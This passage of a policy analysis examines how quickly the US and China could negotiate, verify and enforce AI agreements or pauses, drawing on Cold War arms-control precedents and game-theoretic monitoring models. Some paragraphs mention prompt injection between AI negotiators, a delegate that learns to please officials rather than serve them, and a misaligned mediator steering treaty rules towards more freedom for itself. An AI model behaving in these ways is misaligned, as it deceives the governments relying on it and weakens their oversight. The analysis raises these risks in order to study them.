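| September 1986 | Stockholm Document | Earlier notice of smaller exercises, and short-notice inspections that the host could not refuse |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | Inspections of missile sites and continuous monitoring of one production plant on each side |

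The Helsinki steps were *confidence-building measures*, which reduce the risk of conflict through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Relations became much worse partway through the twelve years in the table. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and the first talks on intermediate-range missiles broke down in 1983. The table is therefore weak evidence that such measures gradually produced enough trust for inspections.

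Coe and Vaynman's account of the missile talks suggests more recent causes. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. When talks resumed in 1985, it developed the narrower plan with the sensor. Soviet leaders also changed their minds under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. They concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass the generals but would hardly weaken the country.

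The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections two years and nine months after Gorbachev took power. That is probably the better estimate for rivals whose leaders already want an agreement. At s = 1.9, this period would contain more than five years of AI progress at the earlier rate, far more than a two-year head start. Governments could build this trust while they negotiated, so it would not simply add to the negotiating time.

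Political change therefore explains most of the timing, although the earlier measures may have made the change easier to act on. Vaynman's 2026 book supports this view, arguing that the uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Diplomats cannot arrange for such an opening to come before takeoff.

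An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later used for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley presents this as evidence that rivals can do joint technical work before they reach political agreement, but warns that AI would require much shorter testing cycles. He suggests that governments or unofficial groups begin with parallel exercises to find out what monitoring systems detect, what sensitive information they expose and how soon they give warning.

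### American and Chinese talks on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the next talks on AI, this time during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents and wanted to discuss rules for runaway AI agents and for hackers who don't work for any government, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold more AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two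 months").

Both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. Washington said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", and Beijing said "in November 2026". The announcements committed the two countries to share views and report incidents, but not to limit or inspect anything.

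On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his warning that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") reported that both sides had confirmed the next round of the official dialogue for 27 November, but this announcement does not establish that the meeting took place.

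According to Bessent, the leaders also agreed at the Shenzhen summit that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a more general account, reporting that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

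This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it will do little to build trust unless each side can find out whether the other is keeping it. The incident channel is a better test. If an American company's AI agents attacked computers in China, Washington would have to decide whether to report an embarrassing failure. Beijing could later compare any warning with what it had learned on its own. Trust would grow slowly, because each such test requires a serious incident that the other side eventually discovers.

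By Cold War standards, the two countries are still close to the Helsinki stage. They have agreed to exchange some information but are not yet discussing the inspections that a limit on AI training would require.

### Whether shared alarm could replace trust

Oliver Guest's four-year forecast for an agreement assumes widespread alarm about AI. Frightened leaders might accept inspections they would otherwise refuse, without waiting for a long record of kept promises. The Cuban Missile Crisis had a similar effect on the test ban talks, although the treaty that followed avoided the dispute over inspections.

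Sceptics think this view is wrong about why rivals arm. NIPP (2026), an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects the idea that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations in order to protect an agreement. If so, a long record of apparent compliance could be weaker evidence of a rival's trustworthiness than it seemed.

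Coe and Vaynman's condition helps clarify the dispute. In the faster example, where a secret effort has a 20% chance of success per period, monitoring had to detect 88% of unfinished efforts. If alarm convinces both governments that an uncontrolled race would be twice as damaging, S rises from 10 to 20 and the required detection rate falls to 31%. But if they also come to believe that winning the race would be twice as valuable, T rises from 50 to 100 and the required rate rises to 94%.

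How much trust an agreement needs depends on what leaders fear. If each fears that the other will win, alarm makes cheating more attractive. Daley similarly argues that a country with a lead has little reason to join a warning agreement if it expects the lead to be decisive. But if both governments believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI will lose control of it, neither gains much, if anything, by cheating successfully, and an agreement would need much less monitoring and trust.

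In November, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But in his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, he rejected any global regulation that would restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (2026) ("Trump opposed global AI regulation at the APEC summit"). The next day, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

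## Estimating how soon AI tools would be adopted and which steps they would shorten

The estimates so far describe how long people would take to negotiate, set up inspections and learn to trust each other. AI could shorten some of this work, but governments have to adopt the tools first, and two rivals must both approve any tool they share.

In Forethought's confidential negotiator, an AI delegate for each government bargains through a neutral mediator. If a company finished a working prototype tomorrow, the United States and China could not use it to negotiate limits on AI training until security agencies had approved it and both sides had tested it. The negotiator would also need a record of success, officials with the authority to act on its proposals, and diplomats who knew how to use it.

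### Security approval

An AI delegate would have to run on a classified network because it would need information about what its government is willing to give up, which is one of the most closely guarded secrets in any negotiation.

The United States took about two years to get its first language model approved for top-secret work. Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* (2024) reported that Microsoft put GPT-4 on its top-secret cloud in May 2024 after about 18 months of work. According to FedScoop, the Defense Department could only test the model there until the service was accredited in January 2025, about 26 months after the work began.

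Approval has since become faster, at least for less sensitive work. FedRAMP, a federal programme, checks the security of cloud services that American agencies want to use. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports the government's estimate that an authorization took about five weeks in 2025, compared with more than a year on average in 2024. The five weeks may not cover the whole process, since FedRAMP (2025) describes the improvement as a shorter final review.

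The Pentagon wants to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Deployment has sometimes taken much longer. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that xAI's model Grok would join the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, "later this month" (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Grok arrived on 31 August (MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*). OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the same day, and both are for unclassified work only. ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

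Some AI systems might already be in place when a future negotiator needs them. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

The faster AI progresses, the more outdated a model becomes while it waits for approval. If approval takes seven months, the model is about thirteen months of progress behind at s = 1.9 and almost six years behind at s = 10. An old model may still be good enough to find a deal, but the other side could easily exploit it with a newer one.

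### Testing by both sides

The Chinese government would put little trust in American approval of the mediator. Chinese engineers would look for hidden instructions that made it favour the United States, and American engineers would be just as suspicious of a mediator built in China. Reading the code would not be enough, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its training. Both sides would have to test the system in many simulated negotiations.

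They would also have to test whether one party could trick it. In a large competition between AI negotiators, some used *prompt injection*, text that gets another AI to follow an opponent's instructions (*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025)). A government that discovered such a trick during testing would have a reason to keep it secret until the real talks.

Parties will sometimes gain by misrepresenting what they want, even to a secure mediator. Forethought notes that, according to mathematical results on bargaining, designers can prevent this only by giving up many good deals. They can instead try to make lying rarely worthwhile, or make it hard to tell when it would help. Each government would want to know how much its rival could gain by lying.

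There is no public precedent for rival governments testing an AI negotiator together, so any estimate of how long this would take is a guess. The governments would also have to repeat at least some of the tests whenever the developer updated the model.

### A track record

Experiments with AI mediators are encouraging but small. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) staged 164 disputes about an online purchase of a basketball jersey. A person played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. They could settle the refund, the bad reviews they had given each other and any apologies, or walk away. Some disputes had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator.

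| Mediator | Disputes | Share that ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The evidence that the AI mediator calmed the sellers was clearer. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. However, both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about every issue, which rival governments would be very reluctant to reveal.

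If AI mediation lowered the failure rate from 54% to 47%, an experiment would need about 800 disputes with an AI mediator and 800 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Simonelli's whole treaty dataset contains only 168 negotiations, so there are too few treaties to show statistically whether an AI negotiator helps. That evidence would have to come from smaller deals, such as commercial contracts, or from simulations.

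Officials could also run the tool alongside real talks without acting on its advice, as Forethought suggests for AI arbitrators. They could then compare its proposals with what the human negotiators agreed, though they would have to wait for the talks to finish. Replaying old negotiations would be quicker, but the model's training data may include their outcomes.

A few trials have involved real diplomats. In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries used an AI facilitator in Bonn to organise their priorities and look for common ground. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) reports that this reduced coordination time by 60%, according to feedback after the sessions. But the article comes from the people who run the start-up behind the tool, and it doesn't give the number of participants. The negotiators were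 also preparing a common position, which is easier than getting rivals to accept limits on each other.

### Authority and trained staff

Once a government has approved a tool, its staff can start using it quickly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, gained 1.7 million users in its first nine months, more than half of the department's personnel, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). In a January 2026 memorandum, the Navy told its commands to move to the platform by 30 April.

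Diplomats already use AI for their own preparation. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes an American officer who did several days' work in an afternoon by using three AI systems to analyse reactions to a speech, summarise diplomatic cables and draft recommendations. *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that Germany's Foreign Office uses AI to process documents and support negotiations.

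On 27 November 2026, the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said that AI could propose the text of a diplomatic agreement and then revise it to better reflect Russia's position (TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*). He did not say whether he had used AI in his talks with the United States about Ukraine (Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, "Putin's peace envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, bets on artificial intelligence").

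In each of these cases, AI helps one side prepare a stronger position. That is very different from telling a shared mediator which concessions you would make, so wide use of AI for preparation is weak evidence that governments will soon agree to share that information.

Somebody also has to take responsibility for the result. Vaswani (2026) reports in a Bloomberg column that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built an AI "second brain" from speeches, transcripts and other material. Although he uses it heavily, he says that people can delegate work but not responsibility. Vaswani adds that no serious diplomat would let an AI negotiate the end of the war in Ukraine.

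In a long negotiation, staff would need to be trained to use the AI negotiator more than once. Diplomats change posts every three to four years, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, so most staff trained at the start of a four-year negotiation would leave before it ended. AI could make these handovers easier by answering newcomers' questions from the negotiation's record.

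### How long adoption might take

The table gives a rough range for each step, assuming that both governments want the tool. The figures for testing and the track record are guesses.

| Step | Evidence | Time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Security approval | Months for unclassified work, about 26 months for the first top-secret model | 3 to 24 |
| Testing by both sides | No precedent | 6 to 12 |
| Track record | Only small experiments so far | 6 to 24 |
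| Authority and training | GenAI.mil's first nine months | 3 to 9 |

If the steps had to happen one after another, adoption would take between 18 months and almost six years. But governments could do much of the testing while security agencies were still working, and the tests would add to the track record. One to two years seems a reasonable estimate for two governments that hurry. The evidence covers only American approval, and Chinese approval might take longer.

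If adoption took a year, a two-year head start at s = 1.9 would leave less than three weeks to use the negotiator.

Governments can still begin talks using the assistants they already have, and bring in a shared negotiator if it is ready in time. Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business does, so governments may rely mostly on the assistants.

### Why acceleration might help

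One reason for optimism is that the tools would improve too. Both governments could have as many expert AI translators, lawyers and analysts as their computers could run. There are already signs of this. According to Military Times, the Pentagon told Congress that nine writers in an Army corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. A much larger staff normally takes six to nine months, so the nine writers worked four to six times as fast.

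AI could also consider far more possible agreements than human negotiators can. If a treaty has ten disputed issues with three options for each, there are 59,049 possible packages. An AI that took two minutes to judge each package would need 82 days, but a thousand copies working in parallel would finish in two hours. Forethought also suggests asking what different coalitions would think of each possible agreement.

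The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has built an early version of this, a simulator based on expert data and an archive of 374 peace agreements. Users enter their priorities, and the simulator drafts an agreement and estimates how acceptable each provision would be to the main parties, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's summary of an Economist report.

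Visible danger also makes people want an agreement. Officials can get used to new capabilities that arrive slowly, but a sudden series of alarming ones might convince them that they need a deal now. Negotiators of the chemical weapons ban settled disputes within months once they felt some urgency, and the changes at FedRAMP suggest that bureaucracies can also move quickly when their leaders insist.

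Faster progress could also make the tools available before a leader who is willing to sign leaves office, which may happen within a few years.

Forethought argues that even a small boost to a useful tool matters more when AI is progressing fast, because a few months then make a large difference to what AI can do. It makes four main proposals:

- Collect data on negotiations and create tests that score how well a tool negotiates, so that developers can train models for the task.
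- Build the surrounding software and interfaces early, so that people can use the tool as soon as the underlying model is good enough.
- Persuade AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for these tools once AI does most of the research.
- Prepare institutions to adopt the tools, and develop the privacy technology they would need.

Forethought expects the gain to be only weeks or months for tools that companies already have good reason to build, but possibly years for those they neglect.

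Its claim about small speed-ups is right for some of these proposals but misleading for others. If an agency saves three months by preparing its approval process, it saves three months at any speed, and those months contain more progress when AI is moving faster. But if better training data allow a model to negotiate well one year's worth of progress earlier, the head start G grows by one year, which gives diplomats twelve more months at s = 1 but only five more weeks at s = 10. Better data can still make the tool available before the danger arrives. As progress gets faster, preparing institutions becomes more valuable relative to improving the technology.

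The argument that the tools will improve too has a similar weakness, because a slow takeoff would produce the same tools and give people more time to use them. Acceleration helps coordination only if it changes something else, such as how frightened leaders are or who is in office. Fear could have a large effect, but it might also make leaders more determined to win the race.

### What AI can and cannot shorten

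Whether the tools can keep up depends on how much of the process they speed up.

| Work AI could do faster | Work that depends on people or physical things |
|---|---|
| Drafting and comparing texts | Authorising negotiators and approving concessions |
| Translation | Ratification |
| Searching for acceptable terms | Getting inspectors into sites |
| Analysing inspection data | Making and installing monitoring devices |
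| | Building a track record |

Suppose reaching an agreement takes 48 months, Guest's central estimate, and AI makes 40% of the work ten times faster. That 40% shrinks from 19.2 months to 1.9, while the other 28.8 months stay as they are, so the agreement still takes 30.7 months. Even if AI did its share instantly, 28.8 months would remain. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law: the part that you can't speed up limits the whole. In general, if AI makes a share f of a process a times faster, a process that used to take T months takes

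T × (1 − f + f/a).

The 40% is only an illustration, so the table also shows larger shares.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Time if that share is ten times faster | Time if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.7 months | 28.8 months |
| 60% | 22.1 months | 19.2 months |
| 80% | 13.4 months | 9.6 months |
| 90% | 9.1 months | 4.8 months |

The share of the work that AI speeds up matters much more than the size of the speedup. To fit a 48-month process into what is left of a two-year head start at s = 1.9, AI would have to make about 82% of the work ten times faster.

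AI makes more difference when an agreement would otherwise be only slightly late. With the 40% share and a tenfold speed-up, an 18-month process would take 11.5 months and finish before the head start ran out. The tools would change the outcome only for agreements that would otherwise take between about 13 and 20 months, because quicker ones would be in time anyway and slower ones would still be late. That range covers most of the initial estimate of one to two years in the follow-up to Guest's forecast, so the tools could matter a great deal if frightened governments negotiate that quickly.

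The right share depends on the treaty. AI could have saved little time on the test ban, because negotiators were waiting for Khrushchev's consent, but it could probably have helped them draft the long, technical chemical weapons ban much faster.

The calculation also assumes that the steps happen one after another, but they often overlap. If lawyers spend four months drafting a section while ministers spend six months deciding whether they want it, an AI tool that drafts it in an afternoon saves no time overall.

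Waiting for better tools can take as much time as the tools save. In the 48-month example, AI saves about 17 months. If governments delayed the talks for a year until the shared negotiator was ready, they would gain only about five months overall. If adoption took a year and a half, they would gain nothing.

### Handing decisions to AI

Leaders could save more time by letting AI make some decisions people normally make. They might give their delegates a mandate to settle any technical clause within agreed limits, or let an automated system approve inspectors' requests for access. If this raised AI's share of the work to 90%, the 48 months would shrink to about nine. Leaders could also skip steps, for instance by trusting the mediator without testing it themselves or ordering companies to comply before ratification.

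Small error rates add up over a long treaty. If an AI delegate settles 200 clauses and gets each one right 99% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one is wrong. The errors may also be systematic. In simulated crises, one version of Meta's model Llama chose to use force in 45% of cases, while other models were too willing to give in, according to Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, quoted by UNIAN. These were older models, and newer ones may do better. But a delegate with either tendency would represent its government badly in every negotiation. Forethought warns of a less visible failure, in which a delegate learns to please the officials it works for instead of serving their interests, so they might not discover what they had signed until after it took effect.

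A shared mediator would also be an especially attractive target for spies, since whoever broke into it could learn both sides' limits. An attacker who could alter its proposals might not even need to know those limits. If the negotiations are about restricting AI, a misaligned mediator, one with goals its developers did not intend, might steer both governments towards rules that left it more freedom.

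Delegation can make commitments dangerous even if the AI does what its government wants. A government could program an AI to retaliate against any country that rejected its terms, then announce that nobody could call it off. Its rival would have a reason to do the same first. Forethought warns of such a race to extort others, and warns that people could lock in choices before they understand them well enough. A fast takeoff would increase the pressure to commit early, because the side that waited might soon face a much stronger opponent.

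Speed also removes some of the usual obstacles to abuse. Many officials work on a conventional treaty, and any of them might object. With AI delegates, a handful of leaders could secretly negotiate a bargain, including one that helped them stay in power.

Delegating part of the negotiation to AI would be much safer than delegating all of it. Suppose 20 of the 200 clauses could do serious harm if they were wrong. If the AI settles them alone, there is an 18% chance of at least one error among them. If people review those 20 and catch nine out of ten errors, the chance falls to about 2%. At one clause a day, the review would take four working weeks. Governments could leave the other clauses to AI, provided either side could reopen them later.

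Even Dmitriev, who is enthusiastic about using AI in diplomacy, says that leaving everything to it would be "very dangerous for the world" (Azernews' *Dmitriev*). Trump and Xi have reportedly agreed that a human should take part in military decisions that use AI, so they seem unlikely to let AI make binding decisions about their countries' most important technology. Doing so might first require new legal authority. In the United States, an AI could draft the law in minutes, but Congress would still have to debate and vote on it.

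## Estimating how much time a slowdown would buy

Governments could also gain time by slowing AI down, though how much depends on who takes part. Rivals may overtake a company or country that pauses alone. The two leading countries can wait much longer if they pause together, check on each other, and could each still respond in time if the other cheated.

### What companies have tried

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on making AI do what people intend. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive people or attack computers, and studying them would have revealed little about models that can.

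Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training. He proposes three steps: companies give these evaluators permanent access, companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and the governments of those countries try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to begin voluntarily because laws take time, and he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

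The delays that companies have tried are much shorter than a year. OpenAI stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks in the summer of 2026 (The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). In November, Anthropic put off the main training run of its next leading model until January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that no safety incident prompted it. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. By the same reasoning, a company that paused alone for much longer could expect to fall behind.

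Postponing one training run gains very little time because Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, though the company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January (Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects that his model slightly underestimates the delay. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the source of Gan's 18-month takeoff.

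A waiting period gains more time because it slows the feedback loop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version.

Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For the longer waits, he generously assumes that they begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

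The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once AI improves itself in earnest, so 14-day waits would total twelve weeks. Even the waits that Amodei wants to make law would add less than half of the extra year he hopes for.

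### How long one country could pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, and that a slowdown that long would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

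The US lead over China may last longer than it seems, because a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

Gan's model turns this into arithmetic. A follower advances through its *own research*, which closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, and through *diffusion*, learning from the leader, which closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts, a gap of size X shrinks at the rate

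dX/dt = −(a + δX)

where a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Solving for the moment when X reaches zero gives the catch-up time

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, with u = δX₀/a.

X₀ is the gap when the leader halts, so u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the follower is six months behind and would need about twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. These figures are consistent if u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13%. Diffusion then provides 80% of the follower's progress at first, but contributes less as there is less left to copy.

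| Months after the leader halts | Gap remaining | Follower's speed, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 13% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

If the follower kept its initial speed, it would close the gap in six months. But after six months, 31% of the gap remains and the follower is moving at less than half its initial speed, so it needs another six months.

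The twelve months are therefore an assumption, and the formula shows how much the follower must depend on the leader for it to hold. Two other estimates suggest that China is less dependent than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work, a difference of about seven months. If China got 80% of its progress from the United States, losing that source would set it back by more than nine months in the first year alone.

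The other estimate, from Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so a country with a ninth as much should manage a third of the leader's pace by itself, whereas Gan's follower manages only 13%. Interpolating between the cases in his paper gives a catch-up time of about eight and a half months for a follower at a third of the leader's pace.

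Both ChinaTalk and Parrack nevertheless conclude that the United States has room to slow down. Parrack argues that more computing power means more AI researchers and experiments. But he also considers the objections that China might pool its chips while American companies could not, and that export controls might fail.

The formula partly supports this view, because a leader that slows down can keep its lead much longer than one that stops. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In Gan's calibration, a leader that normally spends 50% of its computing power on capability research could cut this to about 0.86% without ever being overtaken. If the follower could move at a third of the leader's pace, the minimum would be about 5.6%. But at either minimum, the lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving the leader no time to respond if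 anything went wrong.

The leader can also slow the follower down. Export controls on chips reduce the follower's own research, and better security reduces diffusion. In the formula, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months to the twelve months. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up as AI improves, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months.

ChinaTalk considers a different policy, in which American companies keep developing models but release them six months later. China would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. But AI inside the American companies would improve just as fast, so governments would gain no time before those companies built something dangerous.

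### What a mutual pause adds

If the follower pauses too, a pause can last as long as both countries keep to it. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, has the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause they declare their computing power and make their research transparent. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited ones. The plan leaves six years to set this up, if AI stays below the level of top human experts until 2035.

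Plan A puts the international agreement before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom helped write Plan A, now say it may be better to regulate domestically first and then extend the rules to other countries.

In Gan's main scenario, racing at full speed has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, an estimate based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone lowers this to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. A mutual pause is only slightly safer than a unilateral pause of the same length, but it can last longer because a leader pausing alone would eventually be overtaken. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to about 7%, and a 36-month one lowers it to 2.3%.

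These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If the second country's takeoff continues anyway, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

A pause also delays the end of takeoff by less than its own length if companies keep adding chips. On Gan's 18-month path, the research that chips can support doubles every year. If both countries pause for P months at the start, the rest of the takeoff lasts M months, where

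2^(P/12) × (2^(M/12) − 1) = 2^1.5 − 1.

| Length of the pause | Takeoff after the pause | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause postpones the end of takeoff by only about five months. Diplomats still get a full year in which AI doesn't become more capable, but they must finish any remaining work during a faster takeoff. To delay the end of takeoff by the full year, governments would also have to stop the growth in computing power.

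### Why the response window shrinks

Growing computing power also makes a breakout easier. Suppose the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused. The leader's response window is the time until the follower catches up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. At the start of the pause, the window is twelve months. A year later, the gap between the countries is the same, but the follower has enough chips to do its own research twice as fast, so the window is shorter.

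In this approximate formula, doubling a halves u from 3.9 to 1.95, which cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. Another doubling cuts it to about 5.1. Diffusion doesn't speed up with more chips, so the catch-up time falls by less than half each year. Gan's full model gives slightly longer times.

| Months since the pause began | Response window |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
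| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breakout would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even though neither country had visibly gained on the other. Negotiators could write an agreement that requires faster detection each year, or schedule an earlier end to the pause.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

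A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which at some point costs more than governments will pay. Gan assigns a value to each outcome to find that point. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one races and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

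| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and succeeds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country would most like to cheat successfully. But if the other side finds out in time, it will restart its own programme, because it gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. The cheating country then also gets 1.0.

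A government that is considering a breakout therefore compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. The gamble stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If inspections uncover a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of catching it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires

m × w ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

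But the cost of monitoring limits how quickly inspectors can uncover a breakout. Gan sets that cost at 27 × m for each country, where m is the monthly detection rate, and pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. Neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, so inspectors would take at least 18 months on average to uncover a breakout.

The response window therefore has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the *critical window*. The actual response window is 7.10 months at month 18 of the pause and falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last review date at which both governments would choose to continue. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country with 0.7, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race.

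An agreement can satisfy both conditions and still be risky to rely on. At a 32% chance of detection, a government that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even at the start of the pause, when the window is longest, the most monitoring that either country would pay for would miss about half of all breakouts. Missing no more than a tenth would require about three and a half times as much monitoring.

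Nor does meeting the conditions guarantee an agreement. If each country expects the other to race, racing is still the best response.

### What would move the date

The table shows how the last supportable review changes when Gan varies one assumption at a time. The planned pause is 36 months in every case.

| Change | Last supportable review |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
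| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |
| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months | Month 19.1 |

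If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would never really break down. From month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed, so the game would no longer apply. Monitoring technology therefore has a large effect on the date, and so does preparation. A leader that needs two months to get its researchers and data centres working again loses eight months of possible pause.

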